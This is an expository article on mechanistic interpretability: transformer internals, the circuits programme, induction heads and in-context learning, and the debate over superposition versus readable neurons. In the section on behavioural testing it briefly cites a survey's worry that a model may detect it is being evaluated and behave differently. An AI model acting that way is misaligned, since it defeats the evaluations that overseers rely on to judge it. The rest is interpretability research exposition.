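# Mechanistic interpretability through features and circuits, and what counts as a successful explanation

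## What the circuits programme tries to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers identify parts inside the network and work out what each one contributes. A neural network is a very long calculation, mostly multiplication and addition, that depends on a large set of constants called weights or parameters. Engineers choose the form of the calculation and the training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, so nobody designs the method that the finished network uses. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of weights, with no record of what each one does.

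Researchers in the circuits programme, one approach within this field, look for features and circuits. A feature is a unit of a neural network's computation, usually a direction in the space of its internal values, that ideally has one meaning. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that produces a particular behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI started the programme on image-recognition networks, and a team at Anthropic has pursued it on language models since 2021.

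### One prompt through a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a short prompt can illustrate how one works. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as its introductory example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes this prompt with "Austin".

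Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. A lookup table called the embedding then assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

From here on the model keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. A layer has an attention part and an MLP part, so if x is the vector before the layer, the vector after it is

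x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x))

leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation. After the last layer, then, the vector at any position is the original embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added along the way. That is convenient for anyone who wants to take the model apart, because one can split a sum back into its terms and ask where each came from.

The last token of the prompt is the word "is", and its embedding holds no information about Dallas. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they have to bring it over. Each layer contains several heads working in parallel. A head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, uses them to mix information from the residual streams there, and adds the mix to the stream at the current position.

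Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons. There are typically four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The layer passes each value through a simple nonlinear function (a common choice replaces negative numbers with zero), then multiplies the results by a second matrix to get back to the size of the stream. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), attention mostly routes and combines information, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. One would therefore expect a step like getting from "Dallas" to "Texas" to happen in the MLP layers, though this division of labour is only a tendency.

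The last matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities, and here "Austin" gets the highest. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers would go straight from embedding to logits, so it could only predict what tends to follow the current token, which in this prompt is "is". Any improvement on that prediction comes from the heads and MLP layers.

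### Behaviour, influence and mechanism

All of this holds for any prompt, so it does not yet explain why the answer is Austin. At least two explanations are plausible. The model might work in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Or it might have learned a direct association during training, because sentences mentioning Dallas, capitals and Austin are common enough.

Trying the prompt with fifty other cities and counting the correct answers would not distinguish a model that takes the two steps from one that has memorised fifty associations. Developers assess most models with behavioural tests of this kind, which are easy to run. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two models with identical inputs and outputs may compute those outputs in radically different ways, and the difference may show only when the inputs change. They also worry that a model may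 detect that it is being evaluated and behave differently.

Another option is input attribution, a family of methods that score each input word (or each pixel of an image) by how much it influenced the output. Such a method would presumably highlight "Dallas" and "capital". We would expect that result under either story, so it would not help us choose between them. Reliability is also a problem, because different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

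The two stories differ in whether the model forms a representation of Texas between the prompt and the answer, and whether the answer depends on it. Researchers can often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read a fact from a model's internal values, but the model may not use that fact. Showing that it does requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to a value inside the network while it runs, made to see what changes afterwards. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on another input.

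Lindsey and colleagues found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas, for the concept of a capital and for saying "Austin". They then set the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their normal value. The Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed largely the same, and the model output the capitals of other states. In a second experiment, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features identified on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model output "Sacramento".

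It is hard to see why that swap would work if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, so the evidence for an intermediate Texas step on this prompt is good. It doesn't show that the model uses only these two steps, and Lindsey and colleagues report that shortcut reasoning exists alongside them. The example is also one of their successes, and they estimate that they got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

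### The comparison with a compiled program

People in the field often describe their aim as reverse engineering. A programmer writes source code with named variables and readable steps, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions from which most of what made the code readable has gone. A reverse engineer has only the binary and tries to recover what the program does and how. Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a note of June 2022, matched up the pieces:

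| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine that runs it | Architecture, such as the transformer |
| Contents of memory | Activations, the internal values during a run |
| Variable | Neuron or feature direction |

The comparison supports an argument for studying the weights. The number of possible inputs to a language model or an image classifier grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand the model by trying them all. Realistic inputs are far fewer, but Olah argues that they still vary in a great many ways. For example, in any photograph, any object could be entering the frame from any side. Ordinary software also has exponentially many possible inputs, but reverse engineers can understand it without trying them all because the code is a finite description of what the program does on every input. The weights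 of a network are also a finite description, though a very long one.

The circuits programme emphasises features because weights can't be interpreted without them. A weight only records how strongly one internal value affects another, so it has no meaning until somebody knows what the two values represent. Similarly, a reader can't interpret a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah calls finding interpretable units "arguably" the central task, ahead of the search for larger modules.

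It is less clear how far the comparison holds. A binary comes from source code that a person wrote and understood, whereas a network comes from training, and nothing guarantees that a readable version of it ever existed or could exist. The most ambitious statements of the goal assume that researchers can at least construct a readable version. Bereska and Gavves, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), describe the aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the informal notation programmers use to sketch an algorithm. Olah expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program, and he does not expect short answers.

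### Three claims from image models

The programme's founding document is older than this comparison and concerns pictures. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, and put forward three claims that they called speculative:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the simplest case.
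2. Weights connect features into circuits, and researchers can study these circuits rigorously.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" models its three claims about neural networks on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

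Olah and colleagues' best-supported feature is the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at one particular angle. They offered seven lines of evidence for it. When they optimised an image to excite the neuron, they got curves. Photographs that excited it strongly contained curves at the right angle, and so did artificial test images. When they rotated a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next angle started. The neuron's incoming weights look like a method for detecting curves, and later neurons for circles and spirals use its output as one would expect. Finally, when the researchers set all the weights by hand according to their theory, the handmade version behaved much like the original. This last test is demanding because a vague understanding would not be enough to build a working copy. But they could not rule out that the original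 neuron occasionally responds to something else, and many of the smaller weights remained unexplained.

One example of a circuit spans four layers of InceptionV1 and has separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron combines the two, so it responds to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues stressed that a claim like this is falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

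Some neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues suspected that the network represented more features than it had neurons, which they called superposition. This is the main reason why the claim about features refers to directions and not just to neurons.

The word "feature" has never had a settled definition. In the 2022 note, Olah found it unsatisfactory to define features as properties that humans can name, since networks may use properties humans have no words for. But if any function of the input counts as a feature, so does an arbitrary mixture such as "car or cat". He preferred to describe features as the independent units into which a network's internal values decompose, and admitted that this was fuzzy. Four years later, Barez and colleagues required that a feature's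 activity both predict a concept and causally affect how the model expresses it.

Universality, the claim that the same features and circuits recur across models, had the least evidence. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four different image networks, and they called this evidence anecdotal. Barez and colleagues now distinguish two versions of the claim. The weak version, that models arrive at similar algorithms and computational patterns, has support. The strong version, that the internal representations themselves converge on a shared form, rests largely on similarity measures that have proved fragile. The programme could continue without universality, but researchers might have to start again with each new model.

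### From pictures to language, in four steps

The work on image models appeared between March 2020 and April 2021 in Distill, an online journal, as a series its contributors described as early and exploratory. Researchers had to start again with language models, partly because image networks like InceptionV1 have no attention heads. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a series of online papers, continued the work in December 2021, beginning with a paper by Elhage and colleagues. They studied only toy transformers of at most two layers and left out the MLP layers because they had had much less success in understanding those. GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku came just over three years after the paper by Elhage and colleagues.

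The methods changed a good deal in those years, but the plan of work stayed broadly the same. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the methods paper behind the Dallas example, divides it into four steps: break the model into components, describe them, work out how they interact to produce a behaviour, and validate the descriptions.

In the work on InceptionV1, the components were mostly neurons. Ameisen and colleagues instead trained a second network to imitate a language model's MLP layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time. They described each feature from the passages of text that activate it. To describe the interactions, they computed a graph of which features influenced which others on a single prompt. To validate the graph, they suppressed or boosted the features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

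Each step depends on the ones before it, and even describing a feature can go wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, they checked their feature labels against all 10,000 possible sums and found numerous mistakes. From text examples alone, they had taken one feature to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded when the two numbers being added ended in 6 and 9. Few topics allow such a check, because researchers usually can't list every possible case, as with features related to refusing a request.

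An explanation of this kind therefore raises three questions. The first is whether it leaves something out. The two-step account of "Austin" does, since a shortcut operates next to it, and there may be more that nobody has found. The second is whether the model really works that way. The graph of features describes the imitation, which could produce the same output as the original by different internal steps. The third is whether another explanation would fit as well. A successful intervention shows that the parts described affect the model's behaviour to some degree, but someone who divided the model into different parts might arrive at a different description that passes the same test.

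## How attention heads combine into a circuit

The induction head is a good case for trying these questions. It is an attention head that, with help from another head in an earlier layer, continues text that has already appeared in the prompt. Elhage and colleagues described it in December 2021, in transformers small enough to follow the whole calculation. A few months later, a larger group at Anthropic proposed that such heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. The description has held up much better than the proposal, and Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as the case study in three chapters of their survey.

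### The output as a sum over paths

If we ignore normalisation, a transformer without MLP layers computes almost entirely by matrix multiplication. With no layers at all, it reduces to the product W_U W_E of the unembedding and embedding matrices, which can store word pairs such as "Barack Obama".

One attention layer adds a factor in the middle:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

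The middle factor is a sum because the heads add their results to the residual stream, and its first term stands for the stream passing through unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets, as in school algebra, gives

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The whole model, as a map from the prompt's tokens to logits at every position |
| W_E, W_U | The embedding and unembedding matrices |
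| Σ_h | A sum over the attention heads h |
| A^h | The attention pattern of head h: a grid of weights for how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position |
| W_OV^h | The product W_O^h W_V^h, where W_V^h reads from the stream at the source position and W_O^h writes to the stream at the destination |
| ⊗ | Tensor product: the factor on its left mixes positions, and the factor on its right acts on the vector at each position separately |
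| Id | The identity, which changes nothing; to the left of ⊗ it means that no information moves between positions |

In path expansion, the logits are a sum of terms, and each term is a path from an input token to the logits, so researchers can study the paths one at a time. One path runs straight from the embedding to the unembedding, and each of the others goes through exactly one head. A layer with twelve heads therefore gives thirteen paths.

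But A^h itself depends on the prompt, so Elhage and colleagues imagine two runs. The first records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed, which makes the logits a linear function of the tokens. No similar method works for the nonlinear function in an MLP layer, which is a large gap because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

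To produce its attention pattern, a head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it could attend to. The dot product of the query with each key is a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. In a one-layer model, both vectors come directly from token embeddings, so a single matrix, W_E^T W_QK^h W_E, contains the scores for every pair of tokens (W_QK^h combines the head's query and key weights). Elhage and colleagues call this matrix the QK circuit, and it determines where the head attends.

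The other matrix in the head's path, W_U W_OV^h W_E, is the OV circuit. Its entries show how attending to a given token changes the logit of every possible next token. Together, the two circuits describe patterns of an earlier token, the current token and a predicted token, and one can find these patterns by looking for large entries.

The split also explains some odd mistakes. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV circuit receives only the word "keep", so it raises the probability of "mind" and "bay" together, whichever preposition came last. The head therefore also favours "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read through the matrices.

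"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" tests whether the heads in a one-layer model copy, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's own logit. The test uses the eigenvalues of each head's map from attended tokens to output logits, where a positive eigenvalue indicates a combination of tokens that increases its own logits. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads copied significantly, though positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

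Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of a one-layer model to that of a giant linear regression, where the method is clear but nobody can keep all the contents in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV circuit has some 2.5 billion entries.

### Two heads and "Aunt Sally"

A second attention layer reads from the residual stream after the first has written to it, so later heads can use the output of earlier ones. This output feeds into the later head's query in query composition and into its keys in key composition. Both affect where the later head attends. In value composition, the earlier head's output feeds into the information that the later head moves, and the pair behaves like one extra head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit.

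Induction heads depend on key composition. Take the prompt "Aunt Sally came to lunch, and later Aunt", and assume each word is one token.

1. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Sally" it attends to "Aunt" and writes a record of that word into the stream. The stream at "Sally" now holds two things, the token itself and the token that preceded it.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these records. Its key at "Sally" therefore represents "Aunt".
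3. At the last position, the induction head's query represents the current token, which is also "Aunt". Query and key match, so most of the attention goes to "Sally". The first "Aunt" does not attract it, because the key there represents whatever came before.
4. The OV circuit copies the attended token and raises the logit for "Sally".

In the notation above, the second-layer QK circuit gains a term Id ⊗ A^prev ⊗ W. Id means the query comes directly from the current token, A^prev (the earlier head's attention pattern) means the key comes from one token back, and W has high values where the two tokens are the same. When the prompt contains no earlier copy of the current token, the head attends to the first position and has no effect.

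A one-layer model could also favour "Sally" here, but only if it had learned that "Sally" is a plausible word after "Aunt". The two-layer method doesn't depend on this knowledge, so it should work for any pair of tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, unlike anything in the training data, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights, since the theory implies that the matching and copying matrices should both have mostly positive eigenvalues. When they plotted how positive the eigenvalues of each matrix were, the induction heads clustered in the corner where both values were highest.

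People found the account convincing in large part because it could have failed at either check. It also explains more than the induction head's attention pattern, which shows that the head attends to "Sally" but doesn't show the other head that made the match possible.

The explanation was still incomplete, even for a model this small. Elhage and colleagues had measured how strongly each pair of heads composed and found that only one first-layer head, the previous-token head, mattered. They later discovered a bug in the software they had used for that measurement. The link to the previous-token head remained after the correction, but two of the induction heads also used a head that attends to the last several tokens.

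### The case that induction heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is a model's ability to use the prompt to make better predictions, with no change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers. They meant a loose form of the algorithm, in which the earlier text only has to resemble the current text.

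Olsson and colleagues could not read the mechanism from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. A head counts as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current one last time and raises that token's logit. This definition covers more than one circuit. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, they saw evidence of a different method, where an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and fetches its position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. With this method, the induction head would also attend to "Sally".

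"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Loss is the penalty a model receives for giving low probability to the token that comes next. The paper tracks this score through the training of 34 models.

In every model with more than one layer, the score rose suddenly from below 0.15 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss) to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, had no such jump.

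Olsson and colleagues noted that induction heads and the jump might have a common cause. The models might have been learning at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several. To test this, they built "smeared key" models, in which each key is a trainable mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's key. This removes the need for a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

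Ablation was their strongest evidence. In small models without MLP layers, removing heads one at a time showed that almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with MLP layers the same experiment was only suggestive about the majority, because some of the learning could come from interactions between heads and MLPs. They had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to 13 billion parameters. Their own grading of the evidence was candid about this:

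| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence for large models came partly from examples. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model copied random sequences, and so met the definition, but it also attended to the matching word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another handled lists that labeled a month and an animal 0, a month and a fruit 1, and so on. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. These cases make the loose algorithm plausible, but a few heads can't show how much of in-context learning it explains.

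"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reported that its in-context learning score was about the same for a tiny two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, although the large model predicted better at every position. The paper treated this as a puzzle, but it now looks like a reason to be cautious about the score. Most of the large model's advantage appeared within the first ten tokens, so a comparison between tokens 50 and 500 can't detect it.

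### Function vectors in larger models

Most people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, which is more specific than falling loss. For example, a model given ten words with their opposites, then an eleventh word, will often supply the eleventh word's opposite. Two groups reported in 2023 and 2024 that certain heads carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a run without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

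In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced a head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. The top 2% of heads by this score had no overlap with the top 2% of induction heads in seven of the models, and little in the rest. But the function-vector and induction scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically had induction scores around the 90th to 95th percentile.

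That correlation affects ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell, as earlier researchers had found. But when they spared any head that was also among the top function-vector heads, removing the remaining induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models above a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did serious harm. On the loss-based score, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the margin shrank as model size increased.

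The comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt picked them for their effect on few-shot answers but picked induction heads for their attention on random text. Using separate tasks for selection and testing reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The bias doesn't explain why induction heads did no better than random ones, which is the result that counts against the 2022 proposal. Olsson and colleagues seem to have been roughly right about the quantity they measured, but the inference from it to few-shot learning in large models failed.

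Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, a series with public training checkpoints, they emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them had started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suspect that induction heads help the more complex function-vector mechanism form. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still formed, because ablating a finished model can't show how its heads developed.

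### Two mechanisms in one small network

A toy setting allows more control over which mechanism a network learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next state depends only on the current one, according to a fixed table of probabilities. Each sequence came from one of K chains, and the network had to predict the next state from the sequence itself.

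The network can predict the next state in two different ways. A statistical induction head attends to every earlier occurrence of the current state and averages what followed, which works even for chains that weren't in its training data. A second kind of head, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, averages information about all neighbouring pairs in the sequence into a single "task vector". An MLP layer then uses this vector to predict from one of the tables stored in the weights. When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a run on chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. The task vector seems to be a simple analogue of the function vectors in language models, although the toy result can't establish that they work the same way.

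Gibson and colleagues also offer an explanation for why induction heads appear suddenly. They simplified the network until its behaviour during this transition depended mainly on two numbers, the strength of previous-state attention in the first layer and the strength of matching in the second. Each is of little use without the other, so the loss stays almost flat at first. Weak statistical regularities in the data slowly increase both numbers until the loss drops steeply. Their theory predicted that without one of these regularities, previous-state attention would grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, and this happened when they removed the regularity by resampling the second-to-last state. A simpler strategy, predicting from how often each state occurs, can also delay the transition. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), transformers learned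 much faster on Markov chains where these frequencies were uninformative.

The number of chains largely determined which mechanism a network acquired. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them without forming an induction head. Networks trained on more chains formed one, but with fewer than roughly 7,000 they could still memorise the chains later. The lower threshold depends on how fast a network learns the induction circuit relative to how fast it memorises. Slowing only the learning of the induction circuit roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorisation raised it about tenfold.

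Near the threshold, chance alone could decide whether a network developed an induction head. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, each with a different random seed, on 94 chains. Some developed an induction head early, and others had none after 50,000 training steps. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024) had already argued that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms and that universal claims about it may be infeasible. The 64 runs are a reason to check each network for an induction head, even when another with the same architecture and training task has one.

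## Features, superposition and whether neurons can be read directly

An induction head's job can be described in one sentence, but MLP neurons have been much harder to describe because many seem to respond to several unrelated things. From 2020 the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and much of the field stopped studying neurons directly because of it. In October 2026 one of the researchers who introduced the idea argued that he and his colleagues had misread their evidence.

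### What people mean by a feature

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "feature", which researchers use in at least three ways.

For some purposes, a feature is a property of the input that a person can name. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Such features are easy to test because one can collect French sentences and see what they change inside the model. But this definition leaves out properties people have no word for, which was Olah's objection.

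A feature can also be defined as a direction in activation space, as in *Zoom In*. This definition refers to the network itself, but a layer has infinitely many directions, and nearly all of them are meaningless mixtures. Researchers therefore need another criterion for choosing among them. They usually check whether a direction matches a property people can name or affects the output, which reintroduces human concepts.

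Elhage, Hume and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by suggesting that a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This should rule out Olah's "car or cat", because a network with enough neurons would presumably separate the two. But checking whether a property meets this definition would require training the larger network. The answer may also keep changing with size, if a bigger network has several neurons for different kinds of car where a smaller one has a single neuron for cars.

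### The car that spread into dog neurons

InceptionV1, the image network studied in *Zoom In*, has a neuron that detects cars. That neuron's connections to the next layer appeared to spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the network stored "car" across the dog neurons to save space. As long as few pictures contain both a car and a dog, a later layer should be able to distinguish them by the overall pattern of activity.

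On this reading, polysemantic neurons are a by-product of efficient storage. That was discouraging for anyone who wanted to study neurons. If concepts share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, the grouping is nearly arbitrary, and you can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from knowing one of them.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues built a toy model to see whether training would really produce such an arrangement. The model compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h, then tries to recover the list:

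h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction in the compressed space. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature back by taking the dot product of h with that feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains a constant, called a bias, for each feature. In the artificial training data, each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Errors on some features counted more than errors on others.

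With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how sparse the features were, meaning how often they were zero. When every feature was always active, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a regular pentagon.

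The pentagon is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose each direction has length one. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so their dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions two corners apart have a dot product of cos 144° ≈ −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, its two neighbours therefore also show a reading of 0.31, although both are absent. Researchers call this leak interference. A bias of −0.31 on every feature removes it:

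| Active features (value 1) | Readings of features 1 to 5 before the bias | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias lowers the output for a lone feature from 1 to 0.69. Making every direction about 20% longer and the bias about −0.45 would restore the 1, but any feature with a value below about 0.31 would still be output as 0. The error is worse in the last row, where features 1 and 3 are present but the output shows neither, and instead shows feature 2, which is absent.

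Sparsity makes such collisions rare. If each of the five features is independently active 10% of the time, two or more are active on about 8% of inputs. If each is active 1% of the time, this falls to about one input in a thousand. The benefit of storing an extra feature shrinks in proportion to how often it is active, but the harm from collisions shrinks roughly with the square of that frequency, so the benefit outweighs the harm when features are rare enough.

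The nonlinear function is essential. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features on a single line, one pointing each way. A ReLU readout takes positive values as one feature and negative values as the other, and its error becomes negligible as the features become sparser. No linear readout can account for more than half of each feature's variance. Linear methods also do worse at scale. If k features are active together, a single linear map that recovers every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as k squared, whereas methods that search for a sparse solution need a width roughly proportional to k.

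These results show that superposition can be useful and that ordinary training can produce it, but not that it is the reason MLP neurons in real networks are polysemantic. The vector h in the toy model has no nonlinear function of its own, so it resembles the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. The model also only stores features, and computing new ones is harder. Shi and colleagues report that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network able to compute every task must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

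Neurons can also be polysemantic when feature directions don't overlap. For example, two neurons can represent two features with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere, yet the first neuron responds to both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by overlapping directions from which a decoder can still recover the features, without referring to neurons.

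Many researchers nevertheless took polysemantic neurons as a sign of superposition and turned to sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to separate the overlapping features.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

In early 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues published some evidence for going back to neurons in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits of individual neurons that handle subject-verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents", in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They ranked neurons by estimated influence on the choice, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, roughly the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. Earlier comparisons had used the output of the MLP layer, where the second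 matrix has already mixed the neurons together, and circuits built from those values were about a hundred times larger. The result removed one reason for avoiding neurons, though a small circuit isn't necessarily readable.

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In* at OpenAI and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes much further in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the car and dog circuit was never an example of superposition. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination back out, and he says none does. He attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one.

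*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Cammarata now thinks the famous neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. One could check this the way Olah and colleagues checked curve detectors. If he is right, plain V shapes should excite the neuron, and cats and cars without the shape should not.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, which he blames on flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. He added ordinary improvements, developed since then, that help deep layers learn, and kept the model's size and training data the same. By his assessment, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. Smaller networks had neurons for coarser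 concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger networks split these concepts into narrower ones.

This is probably his best evidence against the old account of InceptionV1. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixtures, a network with the same number should have kept them, and the smallest networks should have had the most. The result also challenges the definition of a feature as anything that would have its own neuron in a large enough network. If bigger networks keep dividing "car", there may be no final list of features for smaller ones to store.

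Cammarata's main estimate for language models is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. MLP neurons in most current language models multiply two values computed from the residual stream, so a neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata treats the two signs, which he calls poles, as separate units. In preliminary audits, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and the team does not yet understand another 2–4% or so. Cammarata reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3.

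Earlier assessments found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic rated the interpretability of neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have changed since then, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

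Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings during training by extending old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

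### Measurements on two language models

In November, Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every forward pass. The model's loss rose by 2.9%, which suggests that the model relies mostly on strong activations. They then traced which earlier neurons drove a given neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped these connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Counting modes is a better test of whether a neuron has a single role than asking whether the texts that activate it look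 alike, because modes reflect how the model uses the neuron. Even by this test, they call some neurons genuinely polysemantic.

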